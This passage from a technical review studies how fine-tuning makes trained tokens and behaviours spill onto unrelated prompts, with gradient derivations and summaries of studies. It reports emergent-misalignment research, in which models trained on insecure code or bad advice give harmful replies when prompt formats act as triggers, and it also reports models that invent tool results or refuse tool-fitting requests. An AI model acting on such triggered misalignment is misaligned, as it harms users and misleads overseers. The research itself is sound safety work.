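Other evidence points to an ordinary loss of knowledge. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it is based on. OpenVLA did worse in nearly every area, with the largest drops on symbols such as traffic signs and arrows. Its performance on colors held up, probably because colors matter in robot tasks. This selective pattern is hard to explain if the model simply emits robot commands whatever the prompt.

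*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports the closest thing to a direct observation of misplaced action outputs. Magma, a model for both conversation and physical or on-screen tasks, often answered with coordinates when the question called for a label. Training the model to point and move could plausibly explain this, but the evaluation compared Magma with other models, not with an earlier version of itself, so it can't show that action training caused the error. A robot model called π0 produced gibberish on the same tests and almost never matched a correct answer.

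*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review from November 2026, calls the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training thin. The evidence for token spillover is thinner still, because most of these studies report scores and not what the models wrote. The output format does seem to matter. In *Actions as Language* (2026), Hancock, Wu and colleagues kept over 85% of a model's question-answering performance by writing the robot's movements in plain language.

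The main cases compare as follows:

| Setting | Trained outputs | Test prompts | Measured rate | Type of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on sentence pairs, mT5 (Wang and colleagues) | "True", "False" | Trivia; translation | 90% of replies after 300 steps; over 99% after 500 | Token |
| Tool training, Qwen3-1.7B (Kovalenko and Redchych) | Tool calls | Requests that no listed tool fits | Wrong calls rose from 18.8% to 64.6% | Choice |
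| Tool training with stock refusals, Qwen3-4B (Kovalenko and Redchych) | Refusal sentences | Requests that a listed tool fits | Replies without a call rose from 0 to 374 of 400 | Close to token |
| Direct tool-use reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B (Yin and colleagues) | Tool calls | Requests with no tool listed | Invented tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4% | Close to token |
| Robot training, OpenVLA (Zhou and colleagues) | Movement tokens | Questions about pictures | Score of 0 on 13 benchmarks | Unknown; shows only lost ability |
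| Mixed agent training, Magma (*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*) | Text and actions | Questions that call for a label | Coordinates "often"; no rate | Possibly token |

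## Why does training on a few tokens raise them on other prompts?

mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" even though no training example paired a trivia question with that answer. This happened because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that raises a token's logit on one prompt usually changes it on others too. The size of the change is simplest to derive for the network's last step, which turns the hidden state into logits.

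### One training step in the output layer

Token $v$ has the logit $z_v = w_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the prompt's hidden state. Suppose a trainer updates only the vectors $w_v$ and takes one supervised step on a prompt whose correct next token is $y$. The loss is $-\log p(y)$. Its gradient is $p(v)$ with respect to each wrong token's logit and $p(y) - 1$ with respect to the correct token's. Over the whole vocabulary, the gradient is the vector $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere.

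Since $z_v$ is the product of $w_v$ and $h$, the gradient for $w_v$ is the matching entry of $p - e_y$ multiplied by $h$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the other way:

$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(e_y - p)_v\,h$$

Now give the model a different prompt, with hidden state $h'$. The logit of each token changes by $\Delta w_v \cdot h'$, so for all tokens together

$$\Delta z(h') = \eta\,(e_y - p)\,(h \cdot h')$$

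The probabilities $p$ are those from the trained prompt. The new prompt enters only through $h \cdot h'$, which is large when the two hidden states are long and point in similar directions. If $h \cdot h'$ is positive, $y$ rises on the new prompt, whatever that prompt is, and the other tokens fall in proportion to their probability on the trained prompt. A word like "Paris" has almost no probability in the middle of a game, so it hardly moves.

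Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the same term for reinforcement learning and proves that the sampled token gains most in every context if the reward is positive and no two hidden states have a negative dot product. Tomihari also measured the similarity of hidden states across 500 requests from a public collection of chat data. The average cosine between two prompts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so no pair was negative. The requests differed in subject but shared a chat format, which may account for some of the similarity.

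### A worked example

The *overlap* between a new prompt and a trained one can be defined as $(h \cdot h')/(h \cdot h)$, which is the fraction of the trained prompt's logit change that appears on the new prompt. It equals the cosine between the two hidden states when they have the same length.

Take an invented case. Training on a game prompt raises two action tokens by 10 logits relative to the word "Paris". The new prompt is "Name the capital of France. Do not explain. Your answer:", and there both action tokens start 6 logits below "Paris". For simplicity, treat each action as a single token and ignore all other words. With an overlap of 0.9, the action tokens rise by 9 and finish 3 above "Paris". Their combined probability is

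$$\frac{2e^{3}}{2e^{3} + 1} \approx 0.98$$

With an overlap of 0.3 they rise by only 3, finish 3 below "Paris", and take about 9%.

| Overlap | Rise on the new prompt | Final position against "Paris" | Combined probability of the action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 below | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 below | 9% |
| 0.6 | 6 | Level | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 above | 98% |

The action tokens' logits rise in proportion to the overlap, but their probability climbs sharply around an overlap of about 0.53, where it passes 50%. A modest increase in overlap around that point takes the model from seeming healthy to nearly always giving a stray answer. The threshold also depends on how far training has gone. If training had raised the action tokens by 20 logits, an overlap of 0.3 would have brought them level with "Paris".

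Tomihari's average cosines, taken literally, would put a typical chat request at about 0.6, in the row where the action tokens get two thirds of the probability. Most fine-tuned models do not fail so badly. One reason is that the starting gap of 6 is invented, and a model that gives its answer a high probability may have a much larger gap. Another is that most training answers are long, so their updates raise many different tokens by a little. Trainers also normally update more than the output layer, and the other parts of the model can learn to treat two prompts differently.

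### The general rule

Many low-rank adapters leave the output layer frozen, so an account of their spillover needs a formula for all the weights. Let $\theta$ stand for every trainable weight. One step on an example $(x, y)$ with loss $L$ changes $\theta$ by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(x, y)$. If the step is small, any smooth quantity $f$ that the model computes on another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

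$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x, y)$$

The right-hand side is an inner product of two gradients. $\nabla_\theta L(x, y)$ gives how strongly the training example pushes each weight, and $\nabla_\theta f(x')$ gives how strongly each weight affects the result on the new prompt. If the two prompts depend on different weights, the product is close to zero, so the training example has little effect on the new prompt. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, the effect of training carries over to the new prompt.

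This is the starting point of the framework that Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use to study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. Applied to all the logits at once, it gives

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\, K(x', x)\,(e_y - p)$$

where the entry of $K$ for tokens $u$ and $v$ is the inner product $\nabla_\theta z_u(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta z_v(x)$. $K$, which researchers call the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, acts as the model's own measure of how similar two prompts are. When only the output layer trains, $K$ reduces to $h \cdot h'$ times the identity matrix, and the earlier formula returns.

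Tomihari splits $K$ into that output-layer part and a second part that comes from changes to the hidden states. The output-layer part scales the push on every token by the same number. The second part can respond to finer differences between prompts, so training can use it to raise "action1" in games without raising it elsewhere, but it can also raise the token on more prompts.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the rule with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. A single large training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" on images of a 9, but had almost no effect on images of a 0, which look less like a 4.

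Ren also looked for the effect in language models of up to about three billion parameters. Ren fine-tuned each model on 5,000 prompts with good answers and tracked the probability of several kinds of reply to 500 of those prompts. One kind was the correct answer to a different training question, and its probability kept rising throughout training. For comparison, Ren also tracked good answers from a test set that the models never trained on. Their probability rose at first and then fell, while the probability of scrambled sentences fell almost from the start.

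Ren argues that two things raise the probability of an answer to another training question: its resemblance to the right answer, and the model's training on it as the answer to its own question. The comparison with the test-set answers supports this, since the model was not trained on those. But a rise from an extremely low probability need not change what a model writes, and Ren tracked probabilities here rather than counting misplaced answers. Training on action tokens should have a stronger effect, because the same one or two strings are the answer to every question.

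The formula drops terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small for one step but can matter over thousands. Ren's reasoning about longer training also assumes that the ranking of influences between examples stays fairly stable. In the digit experiment, that ranking held after the first few dozen passes over the data, although the sizes of the influences changed a lot. The formula is therefore better at predicting whether a token's probability rises or falls on another prompt than at predicting a failure rate.

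Long answers are harder to analyze because every answer token in training affects every position of a possible reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this problem by analyzing only the first token of the reply. The same simplification loses little for action tokens, because an action is at most a few tokens long.

### Why the choices cancel but the format does not

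A training set normally contains both answers, and the updates for "action1" and "action2" cancel only in the difference between the two tokens.

Call the tokens $a$ and $b$, and suppose that both are rare at first. The model takes one step on a prompt with hidden state $h_1$ and answer $a$, and one on a prompt with hidden state $h_2$ and answer $b$. Each step pushes its own target up with a strength of nearly 1 and barely moves the other token. By the output-layer formula, the logits on a new prompt change so that

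$$\Delta z_a + \Delta z_b \approx \eta\,(h_1 + h_2) \cdot h'$$

$$\Delta z_a - \Delta z_b \approx \eta\,(h_1 - h_2) \cdot h'$$

Features that the two training prompts share add up in the first line and cancel in the second. Two game prompts can share the chat template, the table, the answer instruction and the closing "Your answer:", and differ only in the previous round's moves. A question about the capital of France can share the template and the closing words, but it has no previous round. If its products with the two game prompts are 0.62 and 0.58, for example, the combined push is $1.20\eta$, thirty times the difference of $0.04\eta$.

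A balanced training set should therefore teach a model to give some action token on prompts that resemble the training ones, without strongly favoring one. If every training answer is $a$, the updates don't cancel, and the preference for $a$ spreads as readily as the format. This matters for the experiment with "action1" and "action2", where one move was the best in any single round under several of the rewards. The formula would predict the selfish model's preference for the string "action2", although Tennant and colleagues did not measure gradients.

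The shared increase in probability is even larger when an action is split into several tokens. If Gemma's tokenizer splits "action1" into "action" and "1", every legal answer starts with the same token, and the two choices differ only in the second. Every training answer then raises the probability of "action".

Training raises the action tokens together only until the model gives legal answers. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 50% on the training prompts, and no other token has any. A step towards $a$ then raises the logit of $a$ by half a unit, lowers that of $b$ by half a unit, and leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. Further updates affect only the choice between the two tokens. But they also don't train the model to lower both tokens on other prompts, so the rise that has already spread there can remain.

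### A test with shuffled labels

Wang and colleagues checked the order of learning directly. They copied their sentence-pair dataset and randomly shuffled the "True" and "False" labels in the copy. The shuffled labels contain no information about the sentences, so a model can learn from them only that the answer is one of those two words. They then computed the gradients on the real and shuffled labels, using the same batches of sentences, and measured the cosine between the two gradients.

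Before any fine-tuning, real labels and random labels would have moved the weights in almost the same direction (the cosine between the two updates was close to 1), so the first updates taught the model the format and almost nothing about which answer was right. After 400 steps on the real data, the cosine had dropped to about 0.2.

The result agrees well with the derivation. When both labels are rare, the largest part of the error comes from the model not using them, and shuffling does not affect that part. The measurement covers weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, so the pattern is not confined to the output layer. It shows when the model learned the format, but not how the format reached the trivia questions. The two are linked by timing, since the labels spread to trivia in the same few hundred steps. The proposed remedy, which keeps format learning in a removable component,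 reduced the damage to other tasks, which further supports the link.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a large penalty for illegal answers does not teach a model which choices are good from the start, even though a reward can distinguish good choices from bad ones more finely than a label can.

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer $y$, and the update multiplies the supervised push by the *advantage* $A$, which is the reward for $y$ minus the average reward the model currently earns:

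$$\Delta z(h') = \eta\,A\,(e_y - p)\,(h \cdot h')$$

Suppose two legal answers earn 3 and 4 points, every illegal answer earns −6, and each legal answer has a 5% probability at the start. Tennant and colleagues' selfish reward used these values against a cooperating opponent, but the 5% is invented. The average reward is

$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.90 \times (-6) = -5.05$$

The advantages of the legal answers are therefore $3 + 5.05 = 8.05$ and $4 + 5.05 = 9.05$. Training reinforces the worse legal answer almost as strongly as the better one, because both rewards are so far above the average. An illegal answer has an advantage of −0.95.

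The table below shows later stages of training if legal answers stay evenly divided between the two tokens. The average push on each token is the advantage of that answer multiplied by how often the answer occurs. The last column is the combined push on the two legal tokens divided by the difference between their pushes.

| Share of legal answers | Average reward | Advantage of the 3-point answer | Advantage of the 4-point answer | Push towards legality, relative to push towards the better choice |
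|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.05 | 8.05 | 9.05 | 17 times |
| 50% | −1.25 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 9.5 times |
| 90% | 2.55 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 3.41 | −0.41 | 0.59 | 0.2 times |

The 3-point answer keeps a positive advantage until about 95% of answers are legal. Until then, each time the model samples this worse move, the update makes it more likely, both in games and on any prompt with a positive overlap. In practice, the 4-point answer would gradually become more common than the 3-point answer and raise the average reward, so the 3-point answer's advantage would turn negative a little earlier, when between 90% and 95% of answers are legal.

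Training also penalizes illegal answers, which are usually the opening words of ordinary prose, such as "The" or "I". Each time the model samples one, its logit falls on that prompt and, by the same formula, on overlapping prompts. If the right reply to a travel question begins with "The", training therefore raises the action tokens and lowers their main competitor. A reply that begins with "Paris" is less exposed to this drop, because the model rarely samples "Paris" in a game and so is rarely penalized for it.

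A model that already follows answer instructions starts lower in the table and has less to learn about giving legal answers. When 90% of its answers are legal, training pushes it towards the format only about twice as strongly as towards the better choice. This is one reason to expect less token spillover from an instruction-trained chat model than from mT5. Already knowing the format doesn't similarly protect against choice spillover, because the model still has to be trained on the choice.

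Unlike this simple version, Tennant and colleagues' PPO training uses small updates, a KL penalty and a learned estimate of the average reward. These can slow the process or stop it earlier, but they do not remove the large gap between the rewards for legal and illegal answers.

Some of Tomihari's experiments are consistent with the idea that rewarded samples concentrate a model's output. Reinforcement learning on general chat prompts steadily lowered the entropy of Pythia-2.8B's first token, meaning the model spread its probability over fewer opening words. The average entropy was 1.52 after one pass over the high-reward half of the data, compared with 2.44 after one pass over the low-reward half. The prompts used for these measurements came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results show growing confidence within a task, not spillover into another.

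### A shift that nearly every prompt shares

The formulas so far describe separate updates, each with its own overlap. Many updates that move the hidden state in the same direction can add up to a *shared offset*, a shift $b$ of the hidden state that is nearly the same on all prompts. This shift adds $w_v \cdot b$ to the logit of every token $v$, so it favors the same tokens whatever the prompt.

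Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found offsets of this kind in models after preference training, which uses ranked responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model to score the better ones higher. For each of 900 responses, they subtracted the base model's final hidden states from the trained model's at the same positions in the same text, then averaged the differences to get that response's offset. In each of six training runs, the median cosine between a single response's offset and the overall average was above 0.97.

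The offset could grow because the training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of better and worse responses, so a shift that lowers both by the same amount barely changes the loss. When Li and colleagues added the trained offsets from four runs to the corresponding base models, the scores of good and bad responses fell by 15 to 65 logits per token, while the gap between them changed by less than 3.

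If the offset raises one token far enough, that token dominates the output. Llama-2-7B ended up repeating the fragment "textt" in almost every sample, although it still picked the best of four responses on 99.5% of new lists. Similar collapses occurred in 14 of the 17 model lineages trained, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In 12 of these, a single token dominated, and the other two cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". This count comes from training with an unusually demanding ranking loss, for up to six times the base length. With the usual settings of direct preference optimization, a standard method, the offset was smaller and the model did not collapse even after three times the base amount of training.

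The strongest evidence that the offset causes the collapse comes from an injection test. Li and colleagues took a base model without preference training and added the learned offset to its final hidden state at every position. The same token then dominated its output on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same length had no such effect. At a quarter of its full size the offset did not produce the collapse, but at half size the token ranked first at nearly all the positions tested. This is the threshold from the worked example, where action tokens have little effect until they close the gap to the right answer.

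Removing the offset also worked. When half of its effect was subtracted from the collapsed Llama-2 model's logits, the share of degenerate replies on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Removing only the boost to "textt" was less effective, because another token boosted by the same offset took its place.

The derivation for the output layer is the easiest to follow, but these experiments also suggest that most of the spread may happen earlier in the network when all the weights can change. In runs that updated the whole model with the demanding loss, the offset alone made the dominant token the most likely at 98 to 100% of positions, while the changes to the output vectors alone did so at no more than 1.5%.

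The study concerns preference training, and its models collapsed onto tokens that nobody had trained them to produce, so it does not demonstrate over-fitting to action tokens. It supports one part of the account, that fine-tuning can build a shift shared by nearly all prompts in a dataset and that such a shift can force a token into unrelated replies. Li and colleagues did not test whether training on "action1" builds a shift towards "action1". That would be a natural outcome, because when all the training prompts call for an action token, such a shift lowers the loss on every one of them. In the injection test, the researchers added the shift themselves, so the test does not show that a trained model would produce the full shift on its own for a very different prompt.

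The supervised control, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, trained Llama-2-7B on only the best response to each prompt, with no ranking, for three times the base number of steps. This also produced a shared offset, whose directions on good and bad responses had a cosine of 0.99. But the offset raised no token by more than 3.4 logits, and the model did not collapse. If the right answer's logit did not change, a token that started 6 logits below it would still be 2.6 below after a 3.4-logit lift, with about 7% of the probability. The control's answers were responses to driving scenes, so a dataset that repeats one or two labels thousands of times might raise those labels much further.

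## How similar must a prompt be for the effect to reach it?

According to the overlap formula, the closer a new prompt's hidden state is to those of the training prompts, the more exposed the prompt is to the trained tokens. But a developer comparing two prompts sees only their text, which can be alike in some features of format, in subject, or in both. Experiments on these features have found no fixed distance at which the effect stops. How far the effect reaches also depends on what the model learned to output, and two 2024 studies of the same base model, Llama-2-7B, got nearly opposite results.

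### Labels in place of summaries

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on five tasks. In two of them, the model writes text, either a summary of an article or a question that fits a given answer. In the other three, it gives a label for whether a review is positive or negative, whether two sentences are paraphrases, or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples, and tested each 2,000-example model on the other tasks.

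The models trained on labels scored almost zero on both writing tasks. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs were mostly classification labels, so this was token spillover and not just a loss of writing ability. This happened even though the test prompts contained up to four worked examples of the right kind of answer.

Models trained to write generally kept their ability to classify, but the classification test could not have caught stray text, because the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels and took the highest. For the same reason, a model trained on "positive" and "negative" could not have given those words in the paraphrase test, even if it would have written them when generating text freely.

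Every training prompt began with "###". A review came between "### Input:" and "### Sentiment:", and an article to summarize came between "### Input:" and "### Summary:". Yang and colleagues suspected that the shared opening led the models to treat every prompt as the trained task, so they wrote a second set of test prompts without it. The new summary prompt began "Please read the following text:" and ended "Provide a summary:". With these prompts, the model trained on reviews began to produce summaries but still failed to write questions.

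This shows that the prompt format matters, but not that "###" caused the failures. The new prompts also replaced a bare heading with a request in plain English, which makes the task clearer to any model. Keeping the "###" and adding the request would have shown which change mattered. The continued failure at writing questions shows that changing the opening is not always enough.

Yang and colleagues also tried putting one or two worked examples into every training prompt. For the writing tasks, models trained this way did better on unfamiliar datasets and on other tasks than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Their weights also stayed closer to the base model's, with an average change about 7% smaller for question writing and 20% smaller for summarizing. For the label tasks, accuracy on the trained task generally fell, perhaps because the model could copy a label from the examples instead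 of judging the text. Yet these models did better on the writing tasks than ordinary label-trained ones, so the worked examples seem to have reduced the stray labels even where they hurt accuracy.

### Models that went back to ordinary answers

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, also trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on one task at a time. The tasks were writing short Python programs, solving math word problems, and producing poems, recipes or chess games. The researchers then gave each model general requests and had another language model compare its replies with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction training. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

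| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Except for the chess models, the models answered general requests much better than before, although their training data contained no such requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in prose. The model trained on recipes began its answer with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, then listed states.

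For the math model, Hewitt and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, to compare how similar each request was to the math problems with how similar the reply was to the math solutions. When a request was very similar to the training problems, the model replied in the training style, including the special notation for calculations. Most other replies looked ordinary until they ended with four hash marks and a whole number, the standard ending of a solution in the math data.

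That ending is a small but widespread case of token spillover. It may have spread further than the rest of the style because answers tend to end in similar ways. A test that checked only whether replies were sensible could easily miss it.

The chess models answered almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, often with "1. e4". A chess training prompt contained only the two players' ratings, so it shared almost nothing with a question about US states except the chat template. When the training answers are this uniform, the effect apparently reaches even prompts that bear very little resemblance to the training data.

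### What could reconcile the two studies

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Yang and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained answers | Labels, in the models that failed | Mostly long and varied text |
| Learning rate for Llama-2-7B | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Passes over the training data | 2 | Between 5 and 20 |
| Prompt template | Headings marked "###" | Chat template |
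| Worked examples in test prompts | Yes, for writing tasks | No |

The difference in outputs is the best-supported explanation, because the chess models failed under the same template and learning rate that left the poetry models able to answer general requests. The derivation in the previous section also predicts this effect. Training on uniform answers repeatedly raises the probability of the same opening token, so a prompt needs less overlap with the training prompts for that token to become the most likely one. The chess data was also unusual in having no ordinary sentences in its prompts or answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

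The learning rate sets the size of each update, and Yang and colleagues used one 200 times higher. That could plausibly have pushed their models much further from the base model, even with fewer passes over the data. Neither study trained on the same data at both rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Hewitt and colleagues also chose the number of training passes by checking which version best answered a separate set of general requests, which favors models with little spillover. A developer who stops training when accuracy on the trained task peaks, without checking other requests, could end up with a model that behaves more like Yang and colleagues'.

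The template's contribution is harder to judge. Hewitt and colleagues used the same chat template for training and testing, and most of their models still answered normally, so a shared template alone does not bring back the trained style when the answers are varied. They did not test the trained models with a different template, which would have shown whether the chess games depended on the original one.

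### Format as a trigger for bad answers

More recent evidence on prompt format comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, also gives harmful or malicious answers on other subjects. The spillover is in the content of the replies, which vary and need not contain any fixed string, so the rates of these replies can't be read as rates for action tokens. The rates still help show which features of a prompt let the effects of training reach it.

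Betley and colleagues, who discovered the phenomenon in 2025, also trained a model on number sequences with sinister associations. The model gave bad answers mainly when a question's form resembled the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues treat this as an early example of misalignment that depends on cues in the prompt. They cite a similar pattern in GPT-4o trained on insecure code, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked a coding context.

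The pattern is stronger when the training data also contains good answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% on the same questions when a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

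**Answer instructions.** Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested models with and without an instruction much like the one in the "action1" prompts. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice, and ended every training prompt with a request to respond within start and end tags only. When general questions included that request, 12.2% to 22.8% of replies were misaligned. Without it, 0.0% to 1.0% were misaligned, even though the training data held no good answers that could have taught the models to behave well when the request was absent.

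Rewording the instruction weakened the effect but did not remove it. One model gave misaligned replies 21.8% of the time with the original wording, 11.2% when told to wrap its entire response between the tags, and 10.0% when told simply to use them. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the instruction's meaning and not its surface form, but this goes too far because both rewordings still named the same two tags. Asking the model to mark the beginning and end of its reply in some other way would have been a better test.

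The instruction also changed the start of the reply. A model that follows it begins with the same tag as every training answer, so it generates the rest from a context closer to its training data. Something similar could happen when an action token is split into several pieces, because a stray "action" makes "1" or "2" a likely continuation.

The instruction contained the effect better for some subjects than for others. After training on bad financial advice, the models gave misaligned replies 6.25% to 16.25% of the time when prompted without the instruction. Saxena suggests that finance overlaps more with general knowledge than medicine does.

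*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. In some of that data, the model must extract a fact from a passage and reply "YES" or "No". These prompts have a distinctive layout, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The layout had little effect on another model, Qwen2-7B.

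The layout alone evidently led Tülu 3 to give a short answer. The comparison with Qwen2-7B suggests that Tülu 3's own training is the cause, though comparing Tülu 3 with a version trained without the extraction tasks would have been stronger evidence. A one-word reply to a logic question may also be acceptable, so this result is about learned answer length, not about using particular labels in the wrong place.

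Smaller typographical changes can trigger the effect too. Murray and colleagues found that 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's math datasets contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other math data. That dataset's answers often used a Python algebra package. Adding LaTeX to other math questions, without changing their content, raised Tülu 3's use of the package by 50%. The model could not run the code and sometimes made up the results.

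Retraining also established a cause for one fault in Tülu 3. About 250 training examples contained questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with the correct answer that he did not. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the false-invention examples, or adding similar questions about real inventions, reduced these wrong denials. A shared question form was enough to spread the stock reply from false claims to true ones.

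A prompt on the same subject as the bad training examples can also trigger the effect when the good and bad examples share a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes with the same general form, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model later gave misaligned replies to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, but to none from a user bored on a road trip.

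In other settings, the kind of task matters more than the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more evenly across subjects than across tasks. For example, when tutoring in other subjects, models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned than models trained on bad critiques.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated format from content more directly by rewriting the training data. In one dataset, a user asks what music the model likes, and the model names a deliberately unpopular choice. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the model's favorite music, and the function returns the same choice. Models trained on the code version gave fewer misaligned replies to ordinary questions than models trained on the conversational version. Across the models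 and datasets tested, changing the format cut the rate of misaligned replies by an average of 52.5%.

### Can similarity be measured?

Hidden states can be used to measure how similar prompts are without deciding in advance which features count. Li, Dai and colleagues ran 822 questions from a public chat collection through each model before fine-tuning it. They measured the distance between each question's middle-layer hidden state and the average for the training prompts. After they fine-tuned the models on bad answers, another language model scored the fine-tuned models' replies for harmfulness.

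Questions closer to the fine-tuning data got more harmful replies in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. The average was only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not simply due to some questions being more likely to get harmful answers from any model.

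This is a prediction because the distances come from the model before it learned the behavior. But the correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, which hides much of the variation between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worked with single questions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* A statistical model fitted to the hidden states from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores.

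Zhang and colleagues also came closer to testing the mechanism. They found that fine-tuning moved the hidden states of training prompts and test questions in similar directions, and that the movements were more alike where the two sets of prompts had overlapped more before training. This would be expected if updates spread through shared features, but a correlation can't establish the cause.

A prompt's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how small changes in wording affect harmfulness. When Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The correlations between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for added tokens, and from −0.23 to 0.07 for paraphrases. A direction in the hidden states that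 they fitted to earlier harmfulness scores was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. These tests don't directly refute the overlap formula, because they averaged the hidden states over the whole reply, while the formula uses the state just before an answer token. But they do show that a single safe result is weak evidence that slightly different wordings are also safe.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared how well hidden-state similarity and text similarity predict which prompts bring back an unwanted behavior. Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt during training that openly asks for the behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when that prompt is absent. For two behaviors, harmful advice and writing in capital letters, the researchers tried many other system prompts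 to see which ones brought the behavior back. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how often the behavior returned.

| Behavior | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful advice | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

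The capital letters are the case most like action tokens, because they are a surface habit unrelated to the question. The best layer for predicting them was close to the output, which fits the account of logits in the previous section. However, the comparison puts text similarity at some disadvantage, because some of the system prompts included an instruction not to use capitals, and these can look very similar to the training prompt despite having the opposite meaning.

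Kwon and colleagues also measured hidden states in the models after training. By the end of a prompt, the hidden state may already reflect that the model is about to write in capitals, so the similarity could be partly a sign of the behavior rather than an independent predictor of it. Li, Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model before training.

"Similar format" can therefore be measured as the closeness between hidden states, taken from the base model just before the reply begins. None of these studies tested whether that closeness predicts stray action tokens. Testing this would require training a model on a few fixed strings and counting how often they appear in replies to prompts with a wide range of overlaps. Rank correlations would not be enough, because the formula also predicts a sudden rise in the failure rate once the overlap passes a certain point. Tennant and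 colleagues' three payoff-free prompts can't provide this evidence, because all three closely follow the wording of the training prompt.

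## Is the model's earlier ability erased, or only overridden?

When mT5 answered a trivia question with "True", its weights may still have stored the right answer. Fine-tuning would then have *overridden* the ability by making another reply score higher. This happened in the worked example of the output layer, where the action tokens scored higher than "Paris", but "Paris" remained the model's best ordinary answer. Alternatively, fine-tuning could have *erased* the ability by altering the weights that stored the answer.

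If fine-tuning only overrode the ability, changing the prompt, training a little more or removing a small part of the weight change should bring it back. If fine-tuning erased it, the model has to learn the material again and will recover only what the new training data contains. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which studies models trained to forget on purpose, calls forgetting reversible if limited retraining almost restores the old performance. Of the recovery methods it compared, only retraining worked reliably, so the failure of a new prompt is poor evidence that the ability was erased. A correct answer is good evidence that the ability survived, provided the tester did not supply that answer.

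### A wrong guess about the task

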